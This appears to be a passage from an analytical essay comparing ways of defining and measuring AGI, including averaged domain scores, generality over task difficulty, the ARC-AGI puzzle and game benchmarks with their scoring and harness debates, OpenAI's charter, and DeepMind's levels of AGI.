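| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems that habit alone can't solve | 0 | 7 |
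| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
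| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that people can grade a system themselves with the best tests available at the time. It does not measure physical skills or economic value. A score of 100% is a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastery in every domain.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can be misleading. A system that scored 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores for this reason, and they accept that other weightings of the abilities could be reasonable.

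The weights are particularly important for adaptability. The two parts of the list that bear most directly on learning from experience are long-term memory storage, worth 10 points, and a reasoning subtest called adaptation, worth 1 point, in which the system has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses. GPT-5 scored zero on both, and a system could still reach 89% without ever improving on either.

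Some strengths do make up for weaknesses in practice. Developers use long context windows in place of long-term storage, and search tools in place of reliable recall. This gives some support to averaging, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard such workarounds as brittle. Filling a long context window takes a lot of computation, for example, and they argue that this workaround fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

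These scores are dated, and Hendrycks and colleagues' website still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models have uneven results on other tests. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws, 72.6% on operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. The arithmetic mean of these four scores (68.3%) is close to the geometric mean (65.0%) because none of them is near zero. The tests don't match the ten domains, so their scores can't be used to update GPT-5's total.

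### Stricter averages

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system can't be general if it fails completely at something essential, however high its mean. The proposed replacement uses a family of generalised means. For scores s₁, …, sₙ and an exponent p,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

An exponent of 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean. An exponent of −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more than the geometric mean does. As p falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the minimum. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing a single exponent.

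| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = ½ | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

The arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point higher here than in Hendrycks and colleagues' current table.

One of GPT-5's ten scores is zero, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati gets 16 by replacing zeros with a small positive value, which in these calculations is a millionth of the full score. With the current domain scores, this replacement gives a geometric mean of 15. Replacing zeros with a hundredth of the full score gives 39, and using a trillionth gives 4. Fourati suggests treating the replacement value as the smallest ability a test can detect, but no memory test could detect a millionth of an adult's ability. The score of 16 therefore depends mostly on an arbitrary choice,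 which also affects the overall score of 24.

The same setting exaggerates the value of small improvements. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on long-term memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be 54 instead of 15. Raising the memory score from 0% to 1% would account for more than half of that increase, taking the geometric mean from 15 to 39.

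Fourati supports the stricter score by pointing out that it is close to results on some difficult tests. On this score, GPT-5 gets 24 and GPT-4 gets 7. Two versions of GPT-5 got 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles, and GPT-4 got about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence because it covers only two models, each with a different test, and an easier test would have matched a more lenient average.

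Fourati also applied the method to the published scores of four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks, from mathematics contests to reading charts. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 67%. The table shows three simpler ways of combining the same results.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 1.6 |
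| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5.1 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the arithmetic mean and behind it by the geometric mean. The main reason is one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model understands what is on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Claude 36.2%. Without this benchmark, GPT-5.1 leads by both means. Someone who needs a model to operate a computer would want to know about GPT-5.1's low score. But a few very low scores greatly reduce a geometric mean, so the choice of tests matters even more than usual.

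The choice of mean also arises within each domain. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is a weighted arithmetic mean of five subtest scores, including the zero for adaptation. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean would reduce it to 19%, and an unweighted one to 5%.

### Success plotted against difficulty

A system can score unevenly without being narrow. If it scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 on four tasks, it might be a specialist, or the last two tasks might be much harder than the first two. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) therefore treats a system as general if it can do nearly everything up to some level of difficulty, even if it fails at everything harder.

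The method starts with a curve. For each level of difficulty h, let ψ(h) be the share of tasks at that level that the system can do. Capability is the area under the curve:

C = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

To find out whether the successes are packed together at the easy end, Hernández-Orallo calculates a second quantity, m = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, which is larger when the successes are on harder tasks. The spread is then

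√(2m − C²),

and generality is 1 divided by the spread. If a system does everything up to difficulty C and nothing beyond it, m is exactly C²/2. The spread is then zero and generality is infinite.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with equally many tasks at every level.

| | Mean score | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything up to difficulty 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
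| Does half of the tasks at every level | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Does only the tasks above difficulty 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |
| Does everything up to difficulty 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

The first three systems have the same mean score but differ greatly in generality. If half the tasks at each level are chess and half are translation, the second system could be a specialist that does all the chess tasks and none of the translation tasks. The generality measure detects this narrowness even if the tasks haven't been sorted into domains.

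The last row shows why a definition of AGI would have to require high capability as well as generality. A system that can do only very easy tasks may be perfectly general, and the formula gives zero spread even to a system that fails at everything.

Results also depend heavily on how testers measure difficulty. If every chess task had a difficulty below 5 and every translation task a difficulty above 5, the chess specialist would look perfectly general because it could do all the easier tasks. This could easily happen if testers judged difficulty by how often existing systems fail, since translation would count as hard if most of those systems were chess programs. Difficulty based on the tasks themselves, such as the number of steps in a maze, avoids this circularity but is hard to compare across different kinds of task.

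In 2021, researchers applied a rescaled version of the measure to people, other animals and AI systems. A score of 1 means perfect generality, 0 means equal success at every difficulty, and −1 means success only on the hardest tasks.

- **Mazes.** The average generality of 496 people was 0.31, and about 13% of them scored below zero because they failed more on the easier mazes. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.
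- **Letter puzzles.** On puzzles from the C-test, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most people. They solved some difficult sequences and failed on simple ones that followed other patterns.
- **Object recognition.** People were both the most capable and the most general, ahead of macaques and six neural networks. On the easiest images, people and macaques always scored above 0.6, which none of the networks managed.
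- **Remembering smells.** Ten rats had to tell a new odour from up to 71 earlier ones. Most of their curves were nearly flat, so the number of odours said little about whether a rat would succeed.

The maze results are good evidence that capability and generality are separate quantities. But each experiment covered only one kind of task, so it measured how consistently a system handles easier and harder versions of that task. A person with a perfect score on mazes might do badly at every other kind of task. The experiments also measured existing skill rather than learning. To measure learning, testers would need a scale of difficulty that accounted for how much training a task provides and which earlier skills it requires.

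### A defence of expected performance

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think evaluators should stop measuring intelligence, which has no stable definition, and measure generality instead. They define generality as a system's expected performance on tasks drawn from a distribution. This definition does not require a permanent list of important tasks or a hidden trait that explains success. Systems that do well on one task may do well on others simply because the tasks overlap.

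In one illustration, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first maximises average performance over all three sports, and the robot learns to play them all. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds none that meets the conflicting demands of the three sports.

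The story shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden trait. But an average can favour a specialist, as in the earlier example with three environments. Here, a robot that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 would average 0.6 and beat one that scores 0.55 in every sport, even though the first robot can't play polo.

Dhar and colleagues themselves give the main argument against their definition later in the paper. They say that no evaluation should depend only on the mean, because systems with different profiles can have the same mean and behave differently when the mix of tasks changes. They then recommend measuring how success is spread over difficulty. They cite Hernández-Orallo's work for this, but their formula is different:

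spread = √(∫ (h − a)² × ψ(h) dh),

where a is the average difficulty of the tasks the system can do. The table applies both formulas to the four systems from before.

| | Spread, Hernández-Orallo | Spread, Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does everything up to difficulty 5 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Does half of the tasks at every level | 5 | 6.5 |
| Does only the tasks above difficulty 5 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Does everything up to difficulty 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

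Dhar and colleagues' formula for spread measures distance from the system's own average, so a small spread doesn't show that success is concentrated on easier tasks, as they say it does. A system that can do only the hard half of the tasks gets the same spread as one that can do only the easy half. A system also becomes less general by this formula as it masters more tasks, starting from the easiest. Hernández-Orallo's version has neither problem.

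Expected performance is still useful to someone whose jobs resemble the test tasks, come one at a time and matter equally. But a system with high expected performance can have serious gaps, just as an average transfer score can be positive even when transfer hurts performance on half of the tasks.

Dhar and colleagues also offer a statistical argument for testing on many tasks. They claim that if a tester draws n tasks and asks m questions about each, the error in the estimated average shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). That doesn't follow from the previous step of their proof, where one part of the error is proportional to about 1/√m and the other to 1/√n. Asking more questions about each task reduces only the first part.

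Suppose a system has mastered half of all games and always loses the rest. A tester who draws four games and plays 10,000 rounds of each learns almost exactly how good the system is at those four. But the estimated average over all games still has a standard error of 0.25, because another four games could easily include more or fewer that the system has mastered. The claimed rate, applied to all 40,000 rounds, would give an error of about 0.0025. Playing only 100 rounds, one in each of 100 games, would reduce the standard error to 0.05.

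## A test of adaptability in practice: the ARC-AGI series

Nobody can compute Chollet's measure, which divides skill by prior knowledge and experience, so he designed tests to estimate it indirectly. The tests are meant to give every test-taker about the same relevant knowledge and the same small amount of experience. Whoever solves more tasks has then learned more efficiently, so the tester only has to count successes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, maintains the tests and runs yearly competitions on them.

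### Puzzles with a few examples

ARC-AGI-1 appeared with Chollet's paper in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule, such as filling each enclosed area with yellow, turns the first grid in every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The pairs are the only examples provided, and the only prior knowledge required is what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple geometry and the idea that objects hold together.

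According to the foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), scores rose slowly at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model continues to train during the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that scores jumped at the end of that year with OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasons at length before answering.

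ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles in the same format that require longer chains of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds for each one, compared with 30 for the older puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winner of the 2025 competition solved 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second.

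These scores measure learning efficiency only if test-takers start with similar experience, and the foundation thinks recent models did not. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the solutions, and repeat this millions of times. The model has then had extensive practice with this type of puzzle, even though it has not seen the hidden ones.

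The reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think provides some evidence of this. The model received the grids as plain numbers, and its instructions mentioned neither the test nor any colours. It still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. The model had clearly been exposed to ARC-AGI data before, though we can't tell from this how much the exposure raised its score.

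### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting. This makes it a dynamic test in the psychologists' sense, whereas the earlier puzzles were static.

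Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes give no advantage. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. *Schema* (2026), which tests an AI agent on the 25 public games, reports that they have 183 levels in total.

To keep prior knowledge from helping, the designers left out words, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared programs that solve the games, and judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs. This test is a practical version of relative complexity, which Chollet uses to measure how much of one solution is already contained in another.

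The games fall into three sets:

- 25 public games, which anyone can play
- 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models
- 55 fully private games for the competition.

The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics. The foundation never counts public games towards its official scores, because a developer can record a person's moves and have a program replay them. To prove this, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games this way. The semi-private set is somewhat exposed too, since testing a commercial model means sending the games to its provider's computers.

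### What counts as human performance

The foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore means that every game met this threshold, not that a typical person could finish them all. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives figures for the public games that add up to 342 plays, 145 of which (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished one game, but only two of twelve finished another.

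The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's action count. The foundation switched to the median on 14 April 2026 (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026), partly because luck could affect the best scores. On at least one level, an early blind choice could make the lowest action count impossible to achieve, however well the person played afterwards.

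momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objects that the baseline ignores everyone who failed. That is correct, and it matters most on the last levels of hard games, where the median may come from only two people. Failures do lower a person's own score under the same rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. A system with 100% is therefore well above the average person, and one with 50% on the public games is about level.

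### Counting actions

Let h be the baseline for a level and a the number of actions the system takes. If the system completes the level, its score is

min(1.15, (h/a)²).

With a baseline of 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Before April the cap was 1, so a system gained nothing by using fewer actions than the baseline. The technical report's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a maximum of 1.32, but the report's text and the current documentation both give a maximum of 1.15.

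Squaring the ratio penalizes blind trial and error, as intended, but it also affects how the average treats uneven performance. The table shows four agents on many levels with a baseline of 10.

| | Mean actions | Mean level score |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes 20 | 20 | 25% |
| Takes 10 or 30, equally often | 20 | 56% |
| Always takes 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Takes 5 or 15, equally often | 10 | 80% |

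The first two agents use the same total number of actions, but the uneven one scores more than twice as much. It scores 100% on its good levels and 11% on its bad ones, for an average of 56%. Averages of learning speed always favour uneven learners in this way, and squaring strengthens the effect. Without it, the even agent would score 50% and the uneven one 67%. At the human baseline the effect reverses, because the cap removes most of the extra credit for the levels that took only 5 actions.

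A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, and the weight of each level is its number. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two and never finishes the fifth. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 32%.

A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 here. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

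Under the new cap, a system can score 100% without matching the median player on every level of every game. The foundation says that a score of 100% requires this, but that was only true under the old cap. For example, a system that takes five times as many actions as the baseline on the first level and 5% fewer on the other four still gets 100%, because the small bonuses more than make up for the bad start. Players have to discover how the game works on the first level, so a system can explore rather inefficiently there without lowering its final score.

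However, the official test stops a run to save money once it exceeds five times the baseline. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible, since such a slow level could earn at most 4%. But levels come in order, so a system stopped on the first level presumably can't play the rest. A system that needed six times the baseline to understand the game and then matched people on every later level would score 94% without the limit and zero with it. It is unclear how often this happens, but it would hurt systems that learn slowly at first but eventually do well.

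### From below 1% to 100%

The table gives the main scores on the semi-private games in 2026. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls the model's inputs, memory and available actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately minimal and the same for every company. The provider adapter uses memory features that the model's developer built for general use.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
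|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best of four leading models | Below 1% | – |
| 9 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

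The dates come from ARC Prize's list of results, and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the later standard-harness scores from the foundation's 4 December announcement. The list gives 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming a harness. That run probably used the adapter, since the model scored 81.2% with the standard harness.

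The games measure something that the older puzzles don't. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of this gap may be due to the harness, which the list doesn't include for either model.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they began to finish the games, which proved wrong for the best models. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has understood a game plays it about as efficiently as a person. If that holds generally, counting actions adds less information than the designers hoped to a count of completed levels.

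The scores may have risen so fast because the models became better at learning, because the harness gave them a better memory, or because their developers prepared them for this kind of game.

### Memory between moves

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% in July surprised OpenAI, which then looked at how the harness treated the model's memory. The model reasons privately before each move, and the harness deleted this reasoning, including the model's plans, as soon as the move was made. The model could still see its earlier moves and brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded its oldest parts.

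OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

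The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports this 38.3% alongside Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the scores aren't comparable because Opus 5's comes from the harder, hidden games.

Chollet replied that he rejects harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to all of a provider's customers. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies raises a fairness problem, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs. ARC Prize has since published results for both harnesses. It still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down.

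Chollet's distinction fits his formula. A setting that preserves a model's own thoughts contains no information about any game, so it adds neither priors nor experience. It only lets the model use experience it has already gained. A person who forgot every plan after each key press would probably do badly too, and we wouldn't conclude that they were slow to learn. But the standard harness also tests a real skill, writing notes that are good enough to work from later. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with that harness, although it is slightly behind with the adapter.

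Better memory can't account for the whole rise, as a comparison of two OpenAI models shows.

| | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and old material summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both rows use the highest reasoning setting, so Astra's adapter score is 98.6% here, not 99.9%, its best at any setting. Good memory raises the older model's score by 25 points and the newer model's by 36. The newer model scores 49 points higher than the older one on the standard harness and 60 points higher with good memory, even though it faced harder games. OpenAI's harness and ARC Prize's adapter may differ in detail, but hardly by enough to explain a 60-point gap.

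Memory also seems to replace much of the reasoning. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scores between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasons. With the adapter, it scores at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no private reasoning. Oddly, its score on the standard harness is higher with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at the lowest level of reasoning (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its working into the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

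### Preparation for this kind of game

The foundation distinguishes between preparing for particular games and preparing for the whole genre. Keeping the test games hidden prevents the first but not the second, because a developer can generate thousands of similar games for training or write a harness with strategies for playing them.

Before the launch, the foundation asked outside researchers to build harnesses around existing models using three public games. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 with a harness from Duke University and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that hand-built harnesses do not carry over from seen games to unseen ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that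 matches untrained humans* describes the result as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one.

But neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness carried over to one new game and not to another. BP35 is also harder for people. Only two of 14 finished it, while six of 12 finished TR87. The result is good evidence that human strategies can greatly raise a model's score without changing the model, and that an average over games would hide how unevenly they help. It doesn't show that such strategies fail whenever a game is new.

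The competition provides stronger evidence of what preparation can do. Entries run on the fully private games without internet access, on one graphics processor and for at most nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) contrasts these limits with the unlimited runs of commercial models. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track in December with 72.56%. The runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, puts second place 1.4 points behind and third place nearly 12 points further back. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built for the test.

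A small system designed for these games can thus score about as high as GPT-6.2 Astra does on the standard harness, although the two faced different hidden games. The small system still has to learn each hidden game, because its developers have never seen those games. They prepared its way of learning in advance, much as DeepMind did with its adaptive agent, AdA. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that a system can learn new games of this type, but it is weaker evidence that the system would learn other things.

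It is harder to find out whether the developers of commercial models did something similar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, and so could have trained it on similar puzzles. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's improvement. ARC Prize attributes it to stronger logical reasoning, which helps the model explore and plan without guidance.

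On Witness, a private test of interactive puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. On ARC-AGI-3, it had led Anthropic's Fable-class models by 30% to about 20%. Its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was also much smaller on Witness.

In one of Ning's games, which used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

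Greg Kamradt, a researcher behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the first game may not test novelty and that the second may be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Kamradt added that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, and that only detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks could show how broad the improvement was. Ning later agreed that the gains on Witness were broader than they first appeared, but still much smaller than those on ARC-AGI-3.

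Kamradt is right that two games prove little. The gap between the overall gains on the two tests is harder to dismiss, because a general improvement in reasoning should raise both scores, though possibly by different amounts, since the tests differ in scale and mix of games. Most plausibly, Opus 5 became better at learning games in general and was also better prepared for ARC-AGI-3. Nobody has published a similar comparison for GPT-6 Astra or later models, whose scores are far higher.

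Familiarity with other games doesn't always help, either. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examines 160 of their games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises the causes, one of which was that the models mistook new games for ones they already knew.

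### How much of Chollet's formula the score captures

The ARC-AGI-3 score counts actions, which are a rough stand-in for the experience in Chollet's formula. A system that takes fewer actions has usually seen less of the game before mastering it.

The number of actions a player takes still differs from the amount of information it gains. A player who walks into the same wall ten times uses ten actions but gains no new information after the first, so Chollet's formula would count only the first. Players also take many actions to carry out a plan rather than to learn. If the shortest route through a level takes 50 moves, even a player who understands the game perfectly has to make them. Dividing by the human baseline corrects for this, because people have to make those moves too. It also roughly adjusts for difficulty, though the baseline measures how hard a level is for people, not how far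 its solution lies from what a system already knows.

The score does not account for priors. The designers instead try to equalize them by allowing only core knowledge in the games. This works reasonably well for comparing people. But a language model may know thousands of video games, and may have read about the public ARC-AGI-3 games and practised on imitations of them. If this knowledge lets it guess the rules before its first move, as Opus 5 did in the Witness game, it needs fewer exploratory actions and scores higher. Under Chollet's formula, the same knowledge would raise the denominator and lower the score.

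Like Chollet's basic formula, the score does not count computing. The technical report says that the count of actions subsumes time, computing and risk, but this is doubtful for computing because the rules exclude reasoning and tool calls from the count. The games are deterministic, so a system that has worked out the rules can test any number of moves in a simulation before making one. GPT-6 Astra did this when it had access to a code interpreter. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Its human competitors had no interpreter or notepad, so ARC Prize treats the runs with the interpreter as results for the model together with its tools.

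ARC Prize publishes costs alongside the scores. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, and its 99.9% run with the adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The human testers received about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they finished. If the score accounted for cost, GPT-6 Astra would still be well behind the human testers, though prices for a given level of AI performance have been falling quickly.

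ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI, and it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was one. It describes the games as narrow in format, with fixed rules and definite goals. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as the discovery of existing rules. Such tasks may be harder to score in the same way, because a baseline of ordinary players requires that several people out of ten can finish.

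## Where performance and adaptability definitions disagree

ARC Prize stopped short of calling GPT-6 Astra an AGI, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close when he ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that executives thought the model could mark the moment when AI equals human capabilities. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

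Researchers also disagree about current models. For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser asked three of them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than today's models. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, says Astra only does faster what he could do himself. Agüera y Arcas is judging models by the range of things they can do, and Bach by how much experience they needed, which is part of the denominator in Chollet's formula.

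### What OpenAI's charter counts

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Business Standard, this requires a system to be capable across different kinds of work and to operate without a person directing every action. The definition doesn't include learning, so a system with fixed skills would qualify if those skills covered most economically valuable work.

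The charter doesn't list the kinds of work or weight them, so "most" can mean several things. Suppose a system outperforms people at all office work and nothing else, and office work makes up 40% of the hours people work but 60% of their pay. The system is an AGI if we weight work by pay, but not if we weight it by hours.

Weights based on pay would also change as AI spreads. If competition from the system halved the price of office work and nothing else changed, office work's share of total pay would fall from 60% to 30/70, or 43%. The system would no longer count as an AGI, even though it hadn't got worse at anything. Using one year's pay to set the weights permanently would prevent this, but someone would have to choose the year.

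It is also unclear whether GPT-6 Astra meets the charter's definition. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that OpenAI's launch materials included no result for GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. A high score would not have been conclusive, because the test consists of one-off tasks rather than whole jobs that last for months.

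OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly used a different test, whether OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profit. A profit target is an even worse measure of generality, since a narrow system could reach it in one large market. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define the term.

### The levels of AGI

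Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine definitions before proposing Google DeepMind's levels of AGI. They like the charter's focus on results rather than inner workings, but point out that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. They also object that a system creates economic value only when people use it. In their view, a system that could do the work is an AGI even if legal or social obstacles keep people from using it.

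Their levels combine performance with generality, the range of tasks on which a system performs well enough. The examples in the table date from 2023.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early language program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
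| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system has to reach the required performance on most cognitive tasks. Physical tasks add to its generality but are not required.

Above level 1, the comparison group for each task is adults who have the relevant skill, which makes level 2 harder to reach than it sounds. Few people, if any, could match the median translator, accountant and programmer at all three jobs, and on a long list of specialised tasks most people would probably fall short of level 2, although they could learn many of the tasks. Morris and colleagues accept that people are generally intelligent despite such gaps.

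They leave open which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must pass, and whether any are compulsory. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%. With a list of 100 tasks and a required share of 90%, a system could fail completely at ten tasks and still qualify.

Learning could be among those ten. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills a prerequisite for generality, because nobody can prepare a system for every possible use. But they leave open whether a system must always pass the learning tasks. If it must, the levels are partly an adaptability definition. Otherwise, a system that can't learn anything could reach level 5.

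*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits the levels with making generality explicit. But it finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that there is no procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

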